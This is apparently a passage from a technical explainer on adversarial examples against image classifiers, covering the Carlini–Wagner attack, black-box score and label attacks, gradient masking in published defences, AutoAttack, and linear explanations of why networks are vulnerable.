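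In the worked example, DeepFool reaches the tie at (0.575, 0.325) in one step of (−0.025, 0.025), and a slight overshoot then completes the attack. From (0.7, 0.29), however, it goes to (0.62, 0.37) and misses the closer misclassified point on the other side of the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, because it uses only the gradient at the current image.

### The L₂ attack of Carlini and Wagner

Carlini and Wagner kept the sum of a distance and a penalty, but changed the penalty. They minimise

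‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(largest other logit − Z(x′)_t, 0)

where c now multiplies the penalty. As soon as the target logit is the largest, the penalty is zero and only the distance counts. On the image (0.6, 0.3), values of c below 0.025 leave the label unchanged, and every value from 0.025 upwards has its minimum at the tie.

Gradient descent does not find the exact minimum on a real network, so c still affects the result. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but at greater distances, because the first steps reduced the penalty and did little to limit the distance. Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to look for the smallest c that works, with 20 rounds in their comparison of objectives. Each round takes 10,000 steps with the optimiser Adam, so one image and one target can require 200,000 gradients. Most of these steps are a safety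 margin, because in 92% of cases Adam came within 5% of the optimum in the first 1,000 steps.

To keep pixels in range, they replace each one with a new variable w that can take any value:

x′ᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, x′ᵢ lies between 0 and 1, so the optimiser needs no constraint. The chain rule multiplies each entry of the gradient by 2x′ᵢ(1 − x′ᵢ). At (0.6, 0.3) these factors are 0.48 and 0.42, so the gradient (2, −2) becomes (0.96, −0.84). A pixel of exactly 0 or 1 would need an infinite w, and most pixels in an MNIST image are exactly 0. Carlini and Wagner avoid this by making the factor ½ slightly larger.

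Two simpler methods clip the pixels, either after every step or inside the objective. Clipping after every step can disrupt optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. With clipping inside the objective, a pixel past the limit has a derivative of zero and may never return to the valid range. The choice of method mattered little in the tests. With the logit penalty and random targets on MNIST, all three methods always succeeded, and the mean distance was 3.47 with tanh, 3.41 with clipping after every step and 4.11 with clipping inside the objective.

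Gradient descent can also stop at a local minimum. The penalised search from (0.7, 0.29) ends at (0.62, 0.37), as DeepFool does. To avoid this, the search can restart from random points around the original image, no farther away than the best adversarial example so far. A restart at (0.75, 0.30) lies beyond the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. With c = 0.0425, descent from there lowers the first pixel to 0.7 and raises the second to 0.375, which gives the closest solution.

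The last step is rounding, because an image file stores each intensity as a whole number from 0 to 255. The tie at (0.575, 0.325) rounds to (147, 83), where the margin is 0.002, so the network is right again. Lowering the first value to 146 makes the margin negative. Carlini and Wagner repair such cases by changing one pixel value at a time, and report that this never failed. Their success rates are for images after rounding.

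The attacks for the other two norms reuse the same search. The L₀ attack runs the L₂ attack, finds the pixel whose change contributed least, fixes it at its original value and repeats until the search fails. The L∞ attack penalises every change above a threshold τ and lowers τ by a tenth whenever all changes are below it. Penalising only the largest change works badly because the gradient then acts on one pixel at a time and the search oscillates between the two largest changes.

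### Seven objectives

Before settling on this penalty, Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The order was the same on both, so they print only the MNIST results. With the tanh substitution, these were:

| Objective | Built from | Success, random target | Mean L₂, random target | Success, hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | cross-entropy loss for the target | 100% | 4.35 | 100% |
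| f₂ | difference of probabilities, cut off at 0 | 44% | 3.22 | 18% |
| f₃ | smoothed version of f₂ | 44% | 3.47 | 17% |
| f₄ | 0.5 minus the target's probability, cut off at 0 | 55% | 4.03 | 24% |
| f₅ | logarithm of the target's probability | 100% | 3.58 | 100% |
| f₆ | difference of logits, cut off at 0 | 100% | 3.47 | 100% |
| f₇ | smoothed version of f₆ | 100% | 3.53 | 100% |

The means cover only successful attacks, so the low value for f₂ describes the easier 44% of cases. The L₂ attack uses f₆.

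Objectives f₂, f₃ and f₄ use softmax probabilities, which are almost flat where the network is confident. If there are two classes and the correct class's logit exceeds the target's by 10, the target's probability is 0.000045. Reducing the difference in logits by 1, from 10 to 9, raises that probability by only 0.00008, but reducing it by 1 from 0.5 to −0.5 raises the probability by 0.245, about 3,000 times as much.

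No single constant c works at both ends of such a path. The attack needs a very large c to move away from the original image at all, but a c that large makes the distance term irrelevant nearer the boundary. Carlini and Wagner measured a mean gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. With f₄, the c found by their search averaged about a million. The target logit itself changed almost linearly along the straight line between the two images, with a correlation above 0.9.

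They also apply this explanation to cross entropy, but it fits less well there because the logarithm undoes most of the flattening. When the lead drops from 10 to 9, the cross entropy also falls by almost exactly 1. Cross entropy never failed, though they call it the worst performer. A better explanation for its longer distances is that it never reaches zero, so it keeps rewarding confidence in the target after the label has changed.

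The results for f₅ also show that logits are not essential, since f₅ is computed from softmax outputs and came within 4% of f₆. The printed formula for f₅ must contain an error, because it takes the logarithm of 2F(x′)_t − 2, which is never positive. If the intended formula was −log(2F(x′)_t), then f₅ differs from cross entropy only by a constant and the two should have performed alike, but they did not, so the code probably used something else. A successful objective needs a usable gradient far from the target, and a difference of logits is the simplest way to get one.

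The documentation for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox still gives this advice. Users can specify whether a Keras model outputs logits or probabilities, and the documentation states that logits "should be favored when possible to ensure attack efficiency". Using logits also avoids a numerical problem, because in 32-bit arithmetic very large logits can make the softmax gradient round to exactly zero, as happens with defensive distillation.

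### The test on Inception v3

In 2016, the L₂ attack succeeded in 100% of trials on all three of Carlini and Wagner's networks, so only the distances differ. For random targets, these seem to make CIFAR-10 the easiest case and MNIST the hardest, but L₂ distance adds up changes over all coordinates, and the images differ greatly in size. Dividing by the square root of the number of coordinates gives the typical change to one of them:

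| Network | Coordinates | Mean L₂ distance | Change per coordinate | In steps of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 1.76 | 0.063 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.33 | 0.0060 | 1.5 |
| Inception v3 | 268,203 | 0.96 | 0.0019 | 0.5 |

By this measure, Inception v3 needs the smallest change. But the second ranking isn't a fair comparison of architectures either. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, while photographs have intermediate tones everywhere. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks have 10 classes, while Inception v3 has 1,000. The CIFAR-10 network was also badly overfitted, with 98% accuracy on its training data and 80% on new images. Carlini and Wagner also selected test images differently. They used the first 1,000 for the small networks, including those that the network already got wrong, but only correctly classified images for Inception v3.

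Comparing networks on the same data helps separate the network's effect from the data's. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues measured the average change per pixel needed to bring training-set accuracy to zero for six small MNIST classifiers. Two networks, each with two hidden sigmoid layers, needed 0.058 and 0.065. A classifier with no hidden layer needed 0.062, 0.1 or 0.14, depending only on how strongly training penalised large weights. The weight penalty therefore made more difference than the hidden layers did, although the strongest penalty also raised the test error to 20%.

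Results from the older attacks help explain what the 100% means. On Inception v3, the fast gradient sign method succeeded on 2% of images when the target class was random and on all of them when the attack was untargeted. A single step away from the correct class almost always reaches some other class, but seldom a chosen one of the 999. Taking many steps raised the targeted rate to 99%. Both targeted attacks used gradients from the same network, so the 2% reflects the limits of a single step rather than Inception v3's resistance to attack.

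In untargeted L₂ attacks on Inception v3, DeepFool always succeeded, at a mean distance of 0.91, but Carlini and Wagner's attack needed only 0.32. Judging the network by DeepFool alone would have overestimated its robustness almost threefold. An attack gives only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest misclassified input, and a better attack can lower that bound.

### Vision transformers in a 2025 competition

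Attacks also run on transformers in practice. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an annual competition in which each tool receives a network, a set of allowed inputs and a property, and must either prove the property or find an input that violates it. The networks include fully connected, convolutional and residual designs, as well as vision transformers, which classify images.

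One benchmark consists of two small vision transformers for CIFAR-10, with two and three layers. To select hard problems, its proposers first attacked every test image using PGD with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, within an L∞ budget of 1/255. They discarded the images for which PGD found an adversarial example and those that a simple proof method could settle. This procedure does not depend on attention. But the competition report does not state how many images the attack eliminated, and the proposers had trained both networks on PGD examples to make them more robust. The benchmark therefore supports the modest reading of the footnote but provides no success rate for undefended transformers.

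### Scores without gradients

An attacker who cannot differentiate the network may still be able to query it by submitting images. The main constraint is the number of queries, since the owner may charge for them or notice an unusual number.

If the answers include probabilities, the attacker can recover differences between logits from them, because

log(F(x)₁ / F(x)₂) = Z(x)₁ − Z(x)₂

In the worked example, the margin is log(0.525/0.475) = 0.1. Score-based attacks use such numbers in place of gradients. Raising the first pixel from 0.6 to 0.61 increases the margin from 0.1 to 0.12, so the margin's derivative with respect to that pixel is 2. Raising the second pixel by the same amount decreases the margin to 0.08, so the derivative for that pixel is −2. These three queries give the whole gradient, which any of the attacks above can use.

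For n pixel values this takes n + 1 queries, which is prohibitive for Inception v3. The attacker can instead change all the pixels at once in a random direction u, measure how fast the margin changes, multiply u by this rate, and average the results over k directions. The average points towards the gradient, but with much noise. If the entries of u are independent standard normal variables, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about

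√(k / (k + n + 1))

A step along the estimated gradient lowers the margin by this fraction of what an equally long step along the true gradient would. To reach one tenth, the attacker needs about 8 directions for an MNIST image and 2,700 for an image at Inception v3's input size. The formula does not depend on the number of layers or how they are connected. Some score-based attacks try random changes one at a time instead of estimating the gradient, using one query per change and keeping only those that lower the margin.

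Code written for white-box attacks can also run on estimated gradients if a wrapper supplies them through the usual interface. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox lists one such wrapper, the "Query-Efficient Black-box Gradient Estimation Classifier".

### Labels alone

When a model returns only a label, small changes to most images don't change the output, so an attacker has no slope to estimate. The toolbox's wrapper for this case, BlackBoxClassifier, takes the input shape, the number of classes and a function that returns predicted classes. Foolbox includes an attack that, according to its documentation, "requires neither gradients nor probabilities".

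These attacks, called decision-based, usually start with an image that already has a wrong label and move it towards the original. The starting image can be very different from the original. Foolbox has an attack that draws images from a dataset until it has an adversarial example for every input.

Suppose the attacker is trying to change the label of (0.6, 0.3) and starts from (0.6, 0.9), which the network assigns to class 2. The label changes somewhere on the segment between the two images. The attacker queries the midpoint, keeps the half whose endpoints have different labels, and repeats. Ten queries narrow the segment to 1/1,024 of its length and locate the boundary near (0.6, 0.35), 0.05 from the original image.

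At the boundary, even a small step can change the label, so the attacker can use labels to estimate the boundary's direction. The attacker takes small random steps from (0.6, 0.35) and records the label after each. Steps that increase x₁ − x₂ lead to class 1 and the others to class 2. Averaging the steps, after reversing those that led to class 2, gives approximately the direction (1, −1), which is perpendicular to the boundary. The attacker can then move along the boundary to the point nearest the original, (0.575, 0.325), at a distance of 0.035. A real network's boundary is curved, so the attacker has to repeatedly estimate the direction, take a step and search for the boundary again.

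A label contains less information than a score, but on a flat boundary, estimating the gradient from labels takes only about π/2, or 1.57, times as many random directions as estimating it from scores to the same accuracy. A label-based estimate with one tenth of the effect of the true gradient needs about 12 directions on MNIST and 4,300 on Inception v3. Attacks that use labels also take more work because they have to return to the boundary after every step.

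### SobolBox

SobolBox, which Sarthak Das of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar entered in the 2025 competition, takes the same approach to safety properties in general. According to his description, reproduced by Kaulen and colleagues, it makes no assumptions about the architecture. It takes the permitted range of each input and samples the resulting box using a Sobol sequence, a list of points that covers the box more evenly than random ones. It then runs L-BFGS-B, the bounded form of L-BFGS, from the points with the most extreme outputs to find larger and smaller ones. Finally, it checks whether the range of outputs violates the property.

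SobolBox came last of the seven tools that completed the evaluation, with 593.3 points against 1,566.9 for the winner, α,β-CROWN, which analyses the network's computation graph. SobolBox found 317 violations and α,β-CROWN found 1,082. But SobolBox entered only nine benchmarks, so the difference doesn't measure how much knowing the architecture helps. NNV, which analyses networks layer by layer, entered fifteen benchmarks and found 354 violations.

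None of the nine benchmarks that SobolBox entered has more than 800 inputs, and several have fewer than ten. It did not enter the benchmarks with colour photographs, which have at least 3,072 coordinates per image. Covering a box evenly is feasible in five dimensions but not in 3,072, where the box has 2³⁰⁷² corners alone.

When SobolBox finds a violation, it returns the input, which anyone can check by running the network. When it finds none, it can report that the property holds, but its description calls this answer "high-confidence but unsound" because the sample may have missed a violation. Under the strict rules, the judges counted 55 of its results as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. They then repeated the scoring with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, because some counterexamples violated a property on one computer and narrowly satisfied it on another. The tolerance made more of the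 competition's counterexamples valid. SobolBox's total of incorrect results rose by 382 to 437, and the number of properties it correctly reported to hold fell by the same amount, from 1,122 to 740.

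## When gradients mislead the attacker

A gradient attack assumes that the network's operations have useful derivatives and that the numbers on the backward pass are large enough for the computer to store. It also assumes that the same image always gives the same logits, and that the input can change by small amounts. If one of these assumptions fails, the attack may miss an adversarial example that lies within the perturbation budget. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it makes a network look more robust than it is.

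### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, the defence that Carlini and Wagner set out to break in 2016, masks gradients through the size of its logits. It uses a softmax with a temperature T, which divides the logits by T before taking exponentials. The defender

1. trains a network at a high temperature, such as T = 100,
2. records the probabilities it gives for the training images,
3. trains a second network of the same design, at the same temperature, to reproduce those probabilities,
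4. sets T back to 1 and uses the second network.

Papernot and colleagues reported that defensive distillation cut the success rate of their saliency-map attack from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. They argued that distillation smooths the network, and measured gradients up to 10³⁰ times smaller. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) also tested the fast gradient sign method on MNIST in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*. With ε = 0.3, distillation at temperature T = 100 cut the attack's success rate from 88.03% to less than 1.5%.

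Changing the temperature can produce tiny gradients without any smoothing. During training, the softmax receives Z/T, so the network must learn logits about T times larger to reach the usual probabilities. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the ten logits summed to 5.8 on average without distillation and 482 with it. Once T is set back to 1, the softmax receives these large logits undivided.

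A two-class example shows the effect. Let d be the correct logit minus the wrong one. The wrong class then has probability p = 1/(1 + eᵈ), and the derivatives of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the correct and wrong logits are −p and p. In the worked two-pixel network, the image (0.9, 0) has logits (0.9, −0.4), so d = 1.3, p = 0.214 and the input gradient is (−0.43, 0.43).

Multiplying W₂ and b₂ by 100 changes no image's class, and the nearest tie stays at (0.9, 0.375), an L₂ distance of 0.375. But d rises to 130 and p falls to 3.5 × 10⁻⁵⁷. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores p as zero, which makes the whole input gradient zero. The fast gradient sign method uses only the signs of the derivatives, but the sign of zero is zero, so the image does not move. A reduction by a factor of 10³⁰, like the one Papernot and colleagues measured,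 requires d to grow by only about 69.

The margin avoids this problem because it does not pass through the exponential. Its gradient in the enlarged network is (200, −200). With their logit loss, Carlini and Wagner reached the target class for every image on both distilled networks. For random targets, the mean L₂ distance rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. They call the benefit marginal, which understates the near doubling on CIFAR-10, although a distance of 0.60 is still a typical change of less than three intensity steps out of 255 per coordinate. The temperature had no visible effect on robustness. When they varied it from 1 to 100 on MNIST, its correlation with the mean distance was −0.05, although the saliency-map attack failed more often as the temperature rose.

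Dividing the logits by T before the softmax also restores the gradient of the loss. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, used this to repair the saliency-map attack. The original attack took its gradients from the logits, so they could not underflow, but it weighted changes in all logits equally. It would skip a pixel that raised the target logit by 10 if that pixel also raised the logit of a very unlikely class by 15, and distillation magnified such differences. The repaired version used softmax outputs at T = 100 and chose one pixel at a time. It succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images against a distilled network, changing 36.4 pixels on average. It succeeded 86% of the time against an undistilled network, but Carlini and Wagner had adapted the attack to distilled ones.

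The division did not rescue the fast gradient sign method, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

### Large logits without a defence

Ordinary training can have the same effect. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained networks to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. This is an easy task with two classes, and the networks became extremely confident. For one image, a ResNet with 20 layers gave logits of 49.2 and −48.6, and the gradient was zero. For a similar image it gave 18.5 and −18.1, and the gradient was tiny but usable. (The smaller probability for the first image is 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³, which the 32-bit format can still hold at reduced precision. The zero probably comes from hardware or software that discards such numbers.)

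They attacked each network twice with the same variant of PGD, once using cross entropy and once using the difference between the two logits. The table shows the percentage of images that the networks still classified correctly:

| Network | Training images | Loss | ε = 8/255 | ε = 32/255 | ε = 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | empty and filled bubbles | cross entropy | 100 | 100 | 100 |
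| | | logit difference | 100 | 92.1 | 0 |
| ResNet-20 | also partial marks | cross entropy | 30.4 | 64.7 | 64.4 |
| | | logit difference | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CaiT, a vision transformer | empty and filled bubbles | cross entropy | 100 | 99.1 | 0 |
| | | logit difference | 100 | 99.1 | 0 |

A budget of 255/255 lets the attacker replace the image with any other, so no network that predicts both labels can be robust at that budget. The 100% in the first row is therefore due entirely to the attack failing. With cross entropy, the attack worked on the transformer but failed on the ResNet. It also failed on a plain network with three convolutional layers, so the ResNet's shortcut connections don't explain the failure.

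### Substitute derivatives

Some defences put an operation with no useful derivative in front of the classifier. Suppose one rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth before passing the image to the example network. At (0.6, 0.3), a tiny change to either pixel doesn't change the rounded values, so the derivative is zero.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gets around this with backward pass differentiable approximation, which keeps the operation in the forward pass and replaces it with a similar differentiable function in the backward pass. Rounding barely changes the image, so the identity function can stand in for it. The attack then uses the gradient of the network's margin at the rounded image, which is (2, −2). Each step darkens the first pixel by 0.02 and brightens the second by the same amount. After two steps the image is (0.56,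 0.34), which still rounds to (0.6, 0.3). After the third it is (0.54, 0.36), which rounds to (0.5, 0.4), and the network assigns it to class 2.

The forward pass has to use the exact operation. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute in both passes, the attack was much less effective against one defence and failed against another.

Athalye and colleagues applied this and related methods to nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018. All nine had been presented as robust against white-box attackers, but without proof. Seven relied on obscured gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The other two used adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples, and the attacks could not reduce their claimed robustness.

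Thermometer encoding, one of the seven defences, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. In the original evaluation, an attack designed for the encoding left the network with 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp in the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 0%. (They state that rounding the ramp down gives the encoding, but it has to be rounded up.) When the defence also included adversarial training, their attack reduced accuracy from the claimed 80% to 30%, below the 47% achieved by adversarial training alone.

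Substitutes also help when derivatives exist but vanish or explode over a long computation. PixelDefend, another of the seven, uses a generative model to make an image more probable before classifying it. The PixelDefend paper claimed 46% accuracy and described an attack through the whole procedure as too difficult. An attack using a substitute derivative reduced accuracy to 9%. Defense-GAN, which was only partially broken, also uses a generative model, projecting images onto its outputs. The attack on it succeeded 45% of the time.

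### Binarised, quantised and spiking networks

In some networks, the activation functions are steps. A binarised network reduces each activation to one of two values, and a quantised network rounds it to one of a limited number of levels. In a spiking network, a unit accumulates input over time, emits a pulse when the total crosses a threshold, and then resets. These functions all have zero slope almost everywhere. A ReLU is flat only for negative inputs, whereas a step is flat on both sides of its jump.

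Gradient training would fail on such networks too, so their designers usually train them with substitute derivatives. For a binary unit, a common substitute is 1 when the preactivation lies between −1 and 1, and 0 otherwise. For a spiking unit, it is often a smooth bump around the threshold, and backpropagation runs through all the time steps. For a quantised network, the attacker can ignore the rounding in the backward pass, or attack the unrounded network and test the resulting input on the rounded one.

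A substitute gradient can still point in a poor direction. If both ReLUs of the worked network are replaced with a step that returns 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise, the hidden values at (0.6, 0.3) are (1, 0) and the logits are (1, −0.5). With a substitute slope of 1 for both units, the gradient of the margin is (0, −4), so the attack brightens only the second pixel. When that pixel passes 0.4, the second unit switches on and the logits become (0, 0.5), which means class 2. This takes an L∞ change of slightly more than 0.1, but brightening both pixels by slightly more than 0.05 would have the same effect. With a budget of 0.07, the attack therefore fails even though an adversarial example exists.

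Attacks that use only scores or labels do not need the missing gradient, but they require more queries. An attacker can also make adversarial examples on a smooth network and try them against the target.

### Averaging over randomness

A randomised defence makes a new random change to the image or the network at every evaluation. Each gradient therefore applies to one random version, and a step that works against that version may not work against the next.

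Suppose a defence brightens or darkens the whole image by a random amount u, drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1, before passing it to the original example network. For the image (0.7, 0.2), the second hidden unit switches on only if u exceeds 0.05, so the gradient of the margin is (2, −2) three quarters of the time and (0, −4) otherwise. An attacker who computes the gradient only once may get (0, −4) and conclude that the first pixel has no influence. The average gradient, (1.5, −2.5), is the gradient of the expected margin, and the attacker can estimate it by computing the gradient several times at the same image. Athalye and colleagues call this method expectation over transformation.

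Athalye and colleagues averaged gradients over random choices to attack stochastic activation pruning, which randomly sets activations to zero in every layer. Dhillon and colleagues had tested this defence with a single gradient step. Averaging ten gradients at every step reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% with a perturbation budget of 0.031. Another defence, by Xie and colleagues, randomly resized and padded images before passing them to Inception v3. Their strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy, and they thought it was computationally impossible to search over many more random choices. Averaging reduced accuracy to 0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

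### Text

To attack a text model, the attacker has to replace whole words, and each replacement changes a word's vector by a large amount. The gradient with respect to the word vectors can suggest promising replacements, but it describes only the effect of small changes, so the attacker has to run the network on the candidates to see what they do. The number of combinations also grows quickly when several words may change. Numerical distance alone can't define a successful attack, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning and therefore change its correct label.

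### AutoAttack and tailored attacks

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masked gradients:

- a single step succeeds more often than many steps,
- black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks,
- an unlimited budget does not give 100% success,
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none,
- a larger budget does not increase success.

The ResNets in the ballot study show the third and fifth signs on the list. But a defence can mask gradients without showing any of them. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticises treating the list as a conclusive test, particularly for defences that inject noise.

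A more direct precaution is to run several attacks that fail for different reasons. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four of them under the name AutoAttack:

- PGD with cross entropy,
- PGD with a ratio of logit differences, aimed at nine target classes,
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label,
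- Square Attack, which makes random changes and uses only scores.

Both PGD attacks choose their own step size. They start with steps of 2ε and halve them when progress stalls, then continue from the best image so far. The second attack raises the target logit minus the correct logit, divided by the gap between the largest logit and the average of the third- and fourth-largest. For logits of 9, 6, 4 and 2, with the first class correct and the second as the target, this ratio is −3/6 = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves it at −0.5, so the scale of the logits cannot mask it. (The ballot networks have only two logits, which is why Mahmood and colleagues used only the numerator.)

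AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein tested it on 49 deterministic models from published defences and found lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, with a drop of more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. One CIFAR-10 model kept 89.48% accuracy under PGD with cross entropy but 0% under PGD with the logit ratio. Compared with the other attacks, the logit ratio did worst on a network whose activation function keeps only the largest values in a layer and so jumps when their order changes. It left 32.34% accuracy, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left 20.44%. FAB found no adversarial examples for that network.

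For randomised defences, Croce and Hein average 20 gradients at each step. They describe AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, so an evaluator also has to look for weaknesses specific to the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose authors had already tried attacks tailored to them. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that such attacks "cannot be automated". The public leaderboard RobustBench allows for this by listing the lowest known accuracy for each defence alongside the AutoAttack result, as described in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

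AutoAttack is still the standard tool for RobustBench, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), but *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns that results remain sensitive to an attack's settings and implementation. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, calls the state of reliable evaluation "contested and evolving". It cites evidence that even TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, masks gradients under some training settings. It also cites flawed gradients in tests of defences that clean images with a diffusion model, a generative model that removes noise step by step.

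Careful tests can tell some of these cases apart. *Keep It Real* (2025) examines defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One defence, Hyperprior, did well against attacks that used its own gradients, but its accuracy fell sharply under black-box attacks and attacks that used substitute derivatives. Another, built to produce more realistic reconstructions, lost little accuracy under the same attacks. Attacks using its true gradients were the strongest or close to it, as one would expect if those gradients were informative. At a budget of 16/255, though, attacks using substitute derivatives sometimes worked better, so some masking remained.

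The modest reading of Carlini and Wagner's footnote is that the attack algorithm needs no change. Whether that is true therefore depends on what counts as the algorithm. One can minimise a distance plus a penalty on the logits for any of these networks, using substitute derivatives or averaged gradients where necessary, but the published code does not make those adjustments. Given a binarised network whose step functions have the library's default derivative of zero, the code runs without an error message and reports that it found no adversarial example.

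## Why networks of different design share the weakness

Attackers have found adversarial examples for small convolutional networks, Inception v3 and classifiers with no hidden layer, so the cause probably lies in something these models share. Szegedy's group offered the first explanation in 2013. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) summarizes it as the claim that adversarial examples occupy small pockets of the input space that data almost never reach, scattered among ordinary images like the rational numbers among the reals. Later work undermined this explanation by showing that adversarial examples fill whole regions.

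*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, proposed in 2014 that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. This explanation would apply to most designs in use.

### Many small changes add up

Take a score w·x with a fixed weight for every pixel. An attacker who may change each pixel by up to ε raises the score most by moving every pixel in the direction of its weight's sign. The score then grows by

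ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

where m is the average absolute weight. The bracket is the L1 norm of w. The perturbation budget ε stays the same as images get larger, but the change in the score grows with n.

With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.01, an attacker can change the score by up to 0.078 on an MNIST image, which has 784 coordinates, and by up to 15.1 on a 224 by 224 colour image, which has 150,528. Random noise changes the score much less because its effects mostly cancel. If every weight has size m and each coordinate moves up or down by ε at random, the score typically changes by εm√n, which is 0.0028 for the small image and 0.039 for the large one. A classifier can therefore be robust to random noise and still fail when an attacker makes changes of the same size.

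For a linear classifier, the fast gradient sign method finds exactly this worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the attack with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. On all ten digits, the attack with the same ε produced error rates of 99.9% for a softmax classifier without hidden layers and 89.4% for a maxout network, whose units each return the largest of several affine functions. The maxout network assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%.

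Goodfellow and colleagues also tried a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond to the distance between the input and a stored centre instead of computing a weighted sum. The attack still produced an error rate of 55.4%, but the network's average confidence in its mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered images. Such networks generalise poorly, and the deeper variants that resisted the attack had high training error. They suspect that designers choose nearly linear components because these are easy to train, which would help explain why different architectures share the weakness.

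### Extra inputs are not always harmful

The calculation for the two image sizes assumes the same average weight for both. In *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) object that linear classifiers need not be vulnerable.

Suppose we enlarge an image by turning each pixel into four identical ones and give each copy the original weight. The attacker can now change the score four times as much, but the score is also four times as large, so the extra pixels don't change the ε needed to reach the boundary.

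The result is different if the weights have random signs and are unrelated to the image. The score is then typically about mr√n, where r is the root-mean-square pixel value, and the attacker's change of εmn is ε√n/r times as large. With ε = 0.01 and r = 0.5, this ratio is 0.56 for 784 inputs and 7.8 for 150,528. It does not depend on m, so shrinking all the weights does not help. High dimension therefore makes a linear classifier vulnerable if much of its weight lies in directions that contribute little to the score of a real image.

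A classifier with two inputs shows how that can happen. Let the first input be 0 for one class and 1 for the other, and let the second always be 0.5 in the data. The boundary x₁ = 0.5 is at a distance of 0.5 from every example. The tilted boundary

x₁ − 0.5 + 10(x₂ − 0.5) = 0

separates the same data perfectly but is only 0.05 away, because a small change to x₂ is enough to cross it. Accuracy on the data cannot distinguish the two boundaries.

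### Counting linear regions

A deep ReLU network is affine only within each linear region, so whether the argument applies to it depends on how the regions fit together. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks*, describe convolutional, residual and recurrent networks as compositions of piecewise affine functions.

A region ends where some unit's preactivation is zero. This boundary is flat for a unit in the first layer. For a deeper unit, it can bend, but only where it meets a boundary from an earlier layer.

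Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, note that N units allow at most 2ᴺ regions, because each is either on or off. A single hidden layer with N units and n inputs can produce at most

C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n)

regions, where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j units out of N. The worked network with two pixels and two hidden units reaches its maximum of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. With 20 hidden units and two inputs, the maximum is 211, far below 2²⁰ = 1,048,576.

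Arranging the same 20 units in two layers of ten allows more regions. Montúfar and colleagues assign five first-layer units to each input and add their outputs with alternating signs. The sum zigzags, covering the whole range from 0 to 1 on each of five segments. The two inputs together give 25 cells, all mapped onto the same square, so the second layer can cut each cell into 56 pieces, for a total of 1,400 regions. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) quotes an earlier lower bound of only 280. Every further layer can multiply the count again, so the maximum grows exponentially with depth.

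These counts require carefully chosen weights. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, discuss a network that draws a sawtooth with 2ᵏ teeth using 3k + 4 units, so 34 units are enough for 1,024 teeth. Adding a little noise to its weights and biases destroys most of the teeth. They prove that with random weights, the average number of regions along a line grows only in proportion to the number of units. Their fully connected MNIST networks had about one region per unit, and training changed this only slightly. A typical unit's preactivation crosses zero only a few times along a line, so it adds few boundaries.

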